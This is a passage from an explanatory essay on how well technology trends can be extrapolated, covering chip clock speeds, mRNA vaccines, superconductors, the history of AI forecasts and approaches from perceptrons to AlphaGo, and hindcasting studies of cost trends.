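where *C* is its capacitance, a measure of the charge it must move, and *V* is the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink every length by a factor *k* and lower the voltage to match. The capacitance and the voltage both fall by *k*, and the clock speed can rise by *k*. The power per transistor then falls by *k*². So does the area, which means that each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. For three decades smaller transistors could run faster without running hotter.

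This depended on lowering the voltage every time. By the early 2000s the thinnest parts of a transistor were only five or six atoms thick, and current leaked through even when the transistor was off, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. Lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. If *V* stays fixed in the calculation above, the power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat per square millimetre grows by *k*². The step from 130-nanometre to 90-nanometre chips, with *k* about 1.4, would roughly double that heat. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that classical scaling was dead.

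Intel cancelled two chip projects, Tejas and Jayhawk, in May 2004 and turned to processors with two or more cores, each able to run its own program. Its president, Paul Otellini, said, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W" (CRN, *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*). Intel already had evidence that a high clock speed was not essential. The Register (2004) reported that its laptop chip Dothan performed about as well as the Pentium 4 at a much lower clock speed.

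Computation per dollar kept improving. Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI cites data showing that it continued on trend until at least 2011, although the new chips were harder to program. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, then *N* cores speed up the whole program by at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

When *s* is 10%, four cores make the program about three times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The trend therefore continued for graphics and scientific simulation, which are easy to divide among cores, but stopped for many ordinary programs.

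Specialists knew about the heat problem in advance. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel engineer, warned a conference that if chips kept heating up at the same rate, they would soon give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. By February 2004, three months before the cancellations, he was saying Intel would rely more on multiple cores than on clock speed, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. A forecaster who extended the trends in both heat and speed would have seen that they could not both continue.

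### Messenger RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions cells use to build proteins. Most older vaccines contain a weakened or dead germ, or a piece of one. An mRNA vaccine instead gives the body instructions for making one of the germ's proteins, so developers can adapt it to a new disease by changing the mRNA sequence. In 1990, Jon Wolff and colleagues injected mRNA into the muscles of mice and found that the muscles made the protein it encoded.

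Few researchers and companies pursued the approach. The molecule broke down quickly and entered cells poorly. Synthetic mRNA also caused inflammation, because immune cells have sensors that detect foreign RNA and trigger the response to infection. The biochemist Katalin Karikó kept working on it at the University of Pennsylvania, which demoted her in 1995 after she failed to win grants.

Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that some natural RNA from mammals hardly provoked the immune cells. Natural RNA contains many small chemical changes to its building blocks, called nucleosides, while synthetic mRNA had none. In 2005 they reported in the journal *Immunity* that replacing one nucleoside, uridine, with a modified form such as pseudouridine largely prevented the reaction. Three years later they showed that the modified mRNA also produced more protein. By Karikó's account, *Nature*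 had rejected the 2005 paper as incremental.

The first mRNA vaccine came into general use fifteen years after that paper. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of getting RNA into cells. Tiny particles of fat solved this by protecting the RNA and carrying it in. Researchers had developed such particles largely for a different kind of RNA drug, which US regulators first approved in 2018. Work on MERS, an earlier coronavirus, had also shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

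Both of these vaccines used a modified nucleoside. The German company CureVac tested a vaccine with unmodified mRNA. It prevented about 48% of cases in its large trial, compared with about 95% in the first Pfizer–BioNTech trial. The comparison is suggestive at best, because CureVac used a smaller dose and its trial took place when newer variants of the virus were spreading, though CureVac kept the dose small partly because of side effects.

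Someone following the field in 2005 could have learned that one obstacle was gone and delivery was still a problem. By the end of 2019 the necessary parts existed, and companies had tried mRNA vaccines in small human trials, but no regulator had approved one. Forecasters going by past vaccine timelines would have expected to wait several years, while those who checked each obstacle had grounds for expecting a shorter wait. Even they could not have known that the next pandemic would come from a virus whose spike protein researchers had already learned to stabilise.

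### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). Physicists then tried other metals and alloys, and by 1973 the highest known critical temperature was about 23 K, an increase of 19 degrees in 62 years. It did not rise again for thirteen years. The immediate practical goal was 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, because liquid nitrogen is far cheaper than the liquid helium that the metals required.

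In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's laboratory near Zurich found signs of superconductivity at around 35 K in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Most ceramics do not conduct electricity, and Bernd Matthias, who had discovered many of the metallic superconductors, famously advised colleagues to stay away from oxides. Early in 1987 groups led by Paul Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu reached 93 K with a related material containing yttrium, and in 1988 other groups reached about 125 K.

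Progress then slowed sharply. In 1993 a mercury compound superconducted at roughly 135 K, and for the next thirty years nobody confirmed a higher critical temperature at ordinary pressure. Since 2015 researchers have found superconductivity at 200 K and above in hydrogen-rich compounds, but these need more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Nobody has confirmed a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Physicists still lack an agreed theory of the copper ceramics, so they cannot calculate how high the critical temperature of such materials could go.

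Physicists had known since the 1960s that a few oxides become superconducting, and one found in 1975 did so at about 13 K. From this one hint, a forecaster in 1985 could have given oxides some chance, but could not have predicted superconductivity at 93 K within two years.

### How the trends compare

In the table below, the fusion and clock-speed forecasts assume a constant percentage growth rate, and the superconductor forecasts assume an increase of a constant number of degrees per year.

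| Trend extended | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamak triple product, 1969–1995 | ITER's projected level by about 2001 | Planned for 2039 |
| Intel clock speed, 1979–2004 | About 1,300 gigahertz in 2026 | About 6 gigahertz at most |
| Superconductor record, 1911–1973 | 77 K in about 2150 | 93 K in 1987 |
| Superconductor record, 1986–1988 | Room temperature in about 1992 | Not reached at ordinary pressure |

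Extrapolations have erred in both directions, and superconductors provide an example of each. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Extending the 1911–1973 trend in record superconducting temperature at a constant percentage rate puts 77 K in about 2017, still thirty years later than it was actually reached.

Chipmakers got past their obstacle with an idea from their own field. Computers with several processors had existed for decades, and the same companies could put several processors on a single chip. This kind of solution is the easiest to foresee, since the people who face the obstacle already know the alternative. A forecast of computation per dollar stayed accurate through the change, while a forecast of clock speed failed. Broad measures of what users want tend to be safer to forecast because researchers can change methods without breaking the trend.

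Fusion is now benefiting from advances in superconductors. For a given shape and quality of plasma, a tokamak's power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field multiplies the power by 16. SPARC's magnets use tape coated with a relative of the 1987 yttrium ceramic, which can withstand much stronger fields than the older metal superconductors. The Japanese manufacturer Fujikura has been developing such tape for more than 30 years, according to Volný's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*. A fusion forecaster had no reason to follow copper-oxide chemistry in 1985 but did in 2000, and had plenty of time to do so because turning a brittle ceramic into kilometres of flexible tape took so long.

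Messenger RNA, like neural networks in AI, is a revived approach. Its history and that of superconducting tape suggest that some trend forecasts can hold up even though nobody can foresee new ideas. If a new idea in a field usually takes fifteen years to reach practical use, an idea nobody has had yet will rarely upset a five-year forecast of what is in use. Forecasts are more vulnerable where ideas take effect quickly. Fermi's reactor ran four years after the discovery of fission, and the record temperature for superconductivity, which requires only a laboratory sample, more than doubled within about a year of Bednorz and Müller's report.

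Copper ceramics raised the record temperature for superconductivity by about 100 degrees in a few years, but then this new approach stalled too. A breakthrough shows that the old limit was not final, but it is poor evidence of how far the new approach will go.

### The selection problem

These five cases are famous, which limits what a forecaster can infer from them. Suppose 200 lines of inquiry get stuck and 5 recover spectacularly. Historians will write about those 5. If 100 had recovered, a short history would still include only about five of the best stories, so a reader could not tell from it whether 5 or 100 had recovered.

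In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later no regulator has licensed one, although researchers have tried many approaches, including mRNA. An account of vaccine research that covers only successes, such as the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020, makes obstacles look easier to overcome than one that also includes HIV.

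Famous dismissals are selected in the same way. If Anyone Builds It quotes a guess from a 1903 *New York Times* article that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. People repeat that guess, and Rutherford's "moonshine", because events refuted them so quickly. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature, most physicists soon dismissed the claim. That dismissal has held up, and people quote it much less often.

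Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the people who were right. Noddack's suggestion about uranium looks prophetic now, but Pearson reports that she and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43, which gave Fermi's group some reason to doubt her. A forecaster in 1934 would have had to choose her idea from all the others that physicists were ignoring, most of which are now forgotten because they were wrong.

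A list of roadblocks is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out trends that never met a serious obstacle. The five cases can refute the claim that trends always continue, or that a field is finished once it has stalled for a decade. To find out how often trends continue or stalled fields recover, researchers need to choose cases without regard to how they turned out, such as every technology with a long enough record, and then count, as AI Impacts has done for sudden jumps.

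## How did dead ends and revivals shape AI research?

Following one field through its failures and successes avoids some of the bias of picking famous recoveries. Artificial intelligence is a good field for this because several of its approaches stalled, only some of them recovered, and its researchers published forecasts with dates from the beginning.

### The founders' forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true after forty years. The theorem took almost as long, if we count the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program settled in 1996.

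Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He is also often credited with a more extreme forecast, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the early forecasts to their sources, found the article full of errors. Many of Minsky's colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

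Simon had real results to build on. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw he had written a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. In 1958 they wrote that reaching the theorem and the music would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. But their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, saw the same course of events in game playing, problem solving and translation: quick success on easy tasks, then unexpected difficulty. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. He later adopted a name for the mistake from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the *first-step fallacy*. The reasoning it criticises goes like this:

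1. A program performs simple versions of a task.
2. The hard versions differ from the simple ones only in degree.
3. So more work of the same kind will reach the hard versions.

Dreyfus attacked the second premise. He pointed out that a program can look up to twenty moves ahead in checkers because forced captures and blocked pieces limit the possibilities, but that in chess the possibilities multiply too fast. A human chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and then counts out the moves there, and no program could zero in this way. Dreyfus concluded that much of intelligence would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

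Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. In 1967 he lost a chess game to an MIT program, two years after writing that no program could play even amateur chess. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert (1968) answered him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Failing to think of an algorithm for a task does not prove that none exists. The second premise turned out to be true for chess, since programs reached the championship largely by searching deeper. Anyone who relies on the premise has to defend it separately for each task.

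### What a perceptron cannot compute

Simon's programs manipulated symbols according to rules. A rival school trained networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that one school used logic and the other statistics. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold *t* or 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

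Some simple functions are beyond it. *Exclusive-or* is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a perceptron would need weights that satisfy every row of this table:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Correct output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ ≥ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ ≥ *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *t* |

The two middle rows imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at least 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is more than *t*, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy every row, so training cannot find any that do.

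One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Its value, *h*, is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2*h* and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. The total is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, as required.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) went well beyond this example. As Liu explains, the machines they analysed already had a middle layer of detectors, each looking at a limited number of points in an image. The detectors stayed fixed, and only the output unit learned. Minsky and Papert asked how many points the detectors would have to look at for various tasks. One task was parity, which means telling whether an odd number of points are on. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) Their proof runs roughly as follows:

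1. Suppose a machine computes parity for *n* points with detectors that each see at most *k* of them.
2. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points leaves the answers correct.
3. The total that reaches the output unit is then a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of points that are on.
4. As that number rises from 0 to *n*, the correct answer flips *n* times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times.
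5. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

At least one detector therefore has to cover the whole image. Minsky and Papert also showed that deciding whether a figure is in one piece takes larger detectors as the image grows. An ordinary step-by-step program can do this for an image of any size while storing only two positions.

These theorems did not cover networks that train several layers. Nobody in the field had a good way to train such a network in 1969, and Minsky and Papert had only an opinion about what would happen if somebody found one. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, they described their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" but called testing that judgment an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their view the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.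 According to the university course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the message that reached funding agencies was simply that perceptrons don't work.

Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing soon after *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that people came to read the book as a verdict on all neural networks because of not only its mathematics but also the symbolic school's control of money and positions by then. A careful forecaster in 1969 could have accepted every theorem in the book and still given multilayer networks a fair chance of success.

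### Translation and the combinatorial explosion

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the project's leaders predicted that machines would translate whole fields of work within three to five years. Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next decade.

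Bar-Hillel explained that the progress stopped because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the easy ones. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". To translate it correctly, a program has to know that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. A dictionary and a grammar do not contain this fact or the countless others like it.

The government asked a committee called ALPAC to assess machine translation. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had heard Minsky's hopes for AI at a panel in 1961 and replied, "how long do we have to wait?" In 1966 ALPAC reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Human translators did the job better and more cheaply, and there were enough of them. ALPAC recommended research in linguistics and tools to help translators,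 but the agencies largely stopped paying for machine translation. The forecast was accurate for the near term, but in the late 1980s IBM researchers revived the field with a different approach, estimating likely translations from millions of sentences that people had already translated.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. His main technical criticism concerned the *combinatorial explosion*. A program with ten options at each step has 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10^20 sequences of twenty. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill found that programs coped with small demonstration problems and with those where the programmer had supplied enough knowledge to rule out most options. He doubted that general methods would do much better.

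The arithmetic is correct for a program that tries every option, but how many options a program can safely ignore depends on the task. In chess, a method called alpha-beta pruning often lets a program search as if each move had about six options instead of about 35, without changing the move it chooses. Extra speed therefore helped chess programs much more than one might expect from Lighthill's argument.

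According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Many accounts date the first "AI winter" from these years. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because money moved to more practical systems.

### Expert systems

The practical systems were *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A rule might require a certain cable in any order that includes a certain disk drive. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to configure orders, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the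 textbook figures in Muehlhauser's study.

Adding to these systems got harder as they grew. Engineers had to interview specialists and write each rule by hand, and specialists often could not explain how they reached their decisions. Rules also affected one another, so a new rule could cause errors in cases its writer had never considered. A system with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs that might conflict, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Whenever the company's products changed, somebody had to find and revise the rules that mentioned them. Even a system that had many rules about disk drives had no common sense to fall back on when a case fell outside those rules.

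Faster computers did little to reduce these costs, because most of the expense was skilled human work. That work stayed expensive, and each addition to an expert system required more of it. Computer chess, by contrast, had improved steadily because its main input, computing power, kept getting cheaper. The expert-systems boom ended in the late 1980s, when many companies found their systems too costly to maintain and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Rule-based programs are still useful in areas such as tax software, but they have so far been a dead end as a route to general intelligence.

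### The return of neural networks

Multilayer networks needed a way to decide how much each weight in the middle of the network had contributed to an error. *Backpropagation* does this by working backwards from the output. Consider a weight that carries an input *x* into a middle unit. A small change in that weight changes the error at a rate of

*δ* × *v* × *s* × *x*

where *δ* is how strongly the error depends on the output unit's total, *v* is the weight from the middle unit to the output unit, and *s* is the slope of the middle unit's response. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Rosenblatt's units jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold and are flat everywhere else, so *s* is zero and the formula gives no guidance. Units with a smooth response fix that.

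IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) credits the mathematics of backpropagation to the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and its use for training neural networks to Paul Werbos, then a Harvard doctoral student, in 1974. Few AI researchers noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a clear demonstration in 1986, and for over a decade most of the field believed that the method had yet to be found.

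In a 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert still conjectured that no such procedure would work well on large networks, except for problems that were simple in a particular technical sense (Quotewise has the passage). For years the evidence seemed to support them. Small networks read handwritten digits on cheques in the 1990s, but networks with many layers were hard to train. The slope *s* of the smooth units then in use is never more than 1/4. The correction for an early layer is multiplied by one such slope for each layer above it, so after ten layers it may shrink to about a millionth of its size.

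Three changes made deep networks practical. Researchers switched to units whose slope is exactly 1 whenever they are active, so the corrections faded more slowly. Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that online workers had labelled. Researchers also began training networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. Training consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so many cores can share the work.

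ImageNet's organisers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained for about a week on two graphics cards. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%. A forecaster who extended the improvement from 2010 to 2011 in a straight line would have expected the winner's result in 2015. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but the runner-up's score suggests that the older methods were not about to improve as sharply. Most contestants soon switched to neural networks.

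### Did the losing approaches lack merit or machines?

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the computers of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Ordinary processors mostly carry out instructions one at a time, which suited symbolic programs but made large networks very slow. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later a Stanford group trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics processors.

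The transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, also fits Hooker's account. Earlier language networks read a sentence word by word, and each step needed the result of the one before it. A transformer compares every word with every other word. This takes about *n*² comparisons for a sentence of *n* words, which can be more work in total, but graphics processors can do them in parallel during training. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, the task that ALPAC had found disappointing, and it beat the best earlier systems after three and a half days of training on eight processors.

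Calling the outcome a lottery is easier in hindsight. Supporters of any failed approach can say that it only needed better machines, and nobody can refute them until those machines exist. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* also doubts that luck mattered much. Silicon was expensive, so early computers reused one small piece of it for every calculation, and special hardware for neural networks would have needed far too much. On this view, neural networks lost for decades because they cost more than the alternatives.

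Old methods can be tested on new machines, however. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989. The original had taken three days to train, and his laptop took about 90 seconds. When he applied later techniques to the same small set of digits, the network made about 60% fewer errors. The early networks had therefore lacked better techniques as well as faster machines. Expert systems, by contrast, depend on rules written by hand, which is still slow even though computers are many thousands of times faster. A forecaster can ask in advance whether an approach is short of something that is getting cheaper, as neural networks were short of computing power in the 1990s. Muehlhauser (2016) notes that it is still hard to say how much of their later success came from hardware and how much from software.

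### Computer Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so there are roughly 4 billion possible sequences of four moves in Go and 1.5 million in chess. It is also hard to write a formula for who is ahead in Go, while in chess counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate.

| Forecaster | Year | When a computer would reach the top |
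|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years or more |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Blue | 2007 | Within ten years |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | Maybe ten years |

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, had made his forecast less than two years earlier and was off by about eight years, though he had said he didn't like making predictions. Lee had studied AlphaGo's games from the previous October and still expected to lose one game at most.

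Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a better forecast. Strong Go players give weaker opponents extra stones at the start as a handicap. In August 2008 a program beat a professional with nine extra stones, and in March 2013 Coulom's own program did so with four. At that rate, a program would have needed no handicap by late 2016. Coulom's program needed four stones again in March 2014, and using that game instead moves the date to 2018. These are single games against different professionals, so luck partly explains how close the extrapolation came.

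Hsu predicted the date correctly, but he expected a Go machine to win as Deep Blue had, by very fast search. AlphaGo instead used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, and searched among the suggested moves. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that Go requires both "global intuition" and detailed counting out. This describes AlphaGo rather well, although he thought that digital computers could supply only the counting.

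### Who saw the turns coming?

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have been the best forecaster of the early period. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component has a simple job and groups of components perform each function together. This is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that research on such networks had "a long-range future" but that he expected no spectacular results in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He gave no date for such results, which took almost fifty years.

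Insiders also foresaw the end of the expert-systems boom. At a panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", introducing the phrase to the field. He did not say when it would come. Opinions about neural networks were more mixed in those years. Hinton and a few others kept working on them, while Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, an essay reprinted by The Daily Papert, predicted that neither neural networks nor symbolic AI would ultimately win. No published forecast seems to have put the revival of neural networks in or near 2012, or to have described the transformer before 2017.

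The researchers who did give dates for human-level machines had to keep moving them back. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine would set off explosive growth in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. By 1977 John McCarthy, who named the field, no longer gave a date. He thought that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take between five and 500 years.

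## How accurate have extrapolated technology trends been?

Simon, Minsky and Good forecast when machines would reach a goal, and checking those forecasts often meant waiting decades. Forecasts of a measured quantity are easier to check in large numbers. A researcher can take the price of solar panels up to 1990, extend the trend without looking at later prices, and compare the result with the actual price in 2000. This method, called *hindcasting*, is easy to repeat, so researchers can test thousands of forecasts across many technologies instead of relying on a few famous cases.

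### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts. They collected records for 66 products, including chemicals, computer parts, energy sources, household goods and foods, and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper.

They began with a generalised form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. They used the natural logarithm of the cost, because equal percentage changes then become equal steps. Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

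log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + noise

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise differs from year to year, and its typical size is the volatility, *K*. For transistors, the drift is −0.50 and the volatility is 0.24. Their cost therefore falls by about 39% in an average year, but it often ends the year a quarter higher or a fifth lower than it would with drift alone.

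A more familiar method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs. Under this method, costs should return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

Even if the model is right, its forecasts will miss. In the basic version, the expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

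(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where *m* is the number of past yearly changes used and *t* is the number of years ahead. The first *t* comes from future noise, which adds one unit for each year. The *t*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift. A forecaster who estimates it from *m* changes will make an error whose square is about 1/*m*, and repeating that error for *t* years multiplies the square by *t*². The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the volatility from the same short record. For forecasts that look further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the trend itself matters more than future noise.

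For a ten-year forecast of transistor costs based on five past changes, the formula gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60. Multiplying the square root of that, about 7.7, by the volatility gives an error of 1.86 in the logarithm of the cost, or a factor of about 6 in the cost. With 20 past changes, the formula gives about 16.8, and the error shrinks to a factor of about 2.7.

An error of a factor of 2.7 is small compared with the expected 150-fold or so fall in cost. Transistors would reach the forecast cost roughly two years early or late, which is the error in the logarithm of cost divided by the drift. The table below gives the same calculation for other technologies, again forecasting ten years ahead from 20 past changes.

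| Technology | Expected fall in cost | Typical error | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 150-fold | Factor of 2.7 | 2 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 90-fold | Factor of 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | Factor of 1.8 | 6 |
| Primary aluminium | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.4 | 16 |

For aluminium, the typical error is larger than the expected fall in cost, so the forecast is a poor guide to whether it will get cheaper at all. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, but volatility rises slightly less than proportionally with the rate of improvement. So although the costs of fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast, the date when they will reach a given cost tends to be easier to forecast.

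These figures leave out autocorrelation, the tendency for one better-than-average year to follow another. Farmer and Lafond's full model includes it. With the amount of autocorrelation they chose, the ten-year error for transistors becomes a factor of about 3.7 when the forecast is based on 20 past changes and roughly 11 when it is based on five, although the formula is only approximate for such a short record.

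Farmer and Lafond used only five past changes for most of their tests, which made each forecast less accurate but let them make many more. They started from every possible year and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the version without autocorrelation predicts. Setting the autocorrelation parameter to 0.63 made the predicted errors match the real ones.

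Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. The match at almost every distance from one to 20 years is more impressive, since they used the same value for all of them. But when they estimated the parameter directly from the cost records, they got about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

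The tests give some evidence that cost trends last. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell as they used more past changes in cost, up to 16. If rates of improvement had often shifted, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, but few of the records were long enough to test this well.

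Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 works out at about 27 cents. Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents that year, well below the central forecast but inside the model's 95% range. Experts have sometimes done much worse. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

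### Does time or production drive the trend?

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Forecasters call this Wright's law, or the experience curve. For solar modules, each doubling of cumulative production has cut the cost by about 23%.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. When one rule was badly wrong about a technology, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

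The rules agree because production also tends to grow exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by *r* each year, and the logarithm of cost changes by *ω* for each unit of that rise, then the logarithm of cost changes by *ω* × *r* each year. This is Moore's law, with *ω* × *r* as the drift. For solar modules, *ω* is −0.380 and *r* is 0.318, so the drift is −0.121, the same as the value measured directly. Annual production varies, but one slow year barely changes the running total, so cumulative production grows smoothly and is hard to tell apart from time as a predictor of cost.

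The two rules give different forecasts if the growth rate of production changes. If *r* halved for solar modules, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 6% a year instead of 11%, while the Moore's law forecast would stay the same. Wright's law also implies that a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, if production causes the savings. The correlation does not establish this, as Lafond and colleagues point out, since people also buy more of a product because it has become cheaper. Past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which rule to use when investment surges or collapses.

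### What the cost records leave out

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not show a significant improvement. These included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines. They also dropped nuclear electricity, which became two or three times as expensive over the period they studied.

The researchers had a good reason to drop the technologies that failed the test for improvement, since their subject was technologies that improve. But they applied the test to each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. An investor choosing between them in 1960 needed to know which would get cheaper, but the study measures accuracy only for technologies that did. The method could in principle have been applied to nuclear power, because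 it extends whatever trend the data show, up or down. The published results don't show how accurate it would have been for the excluded fifth of the collection.

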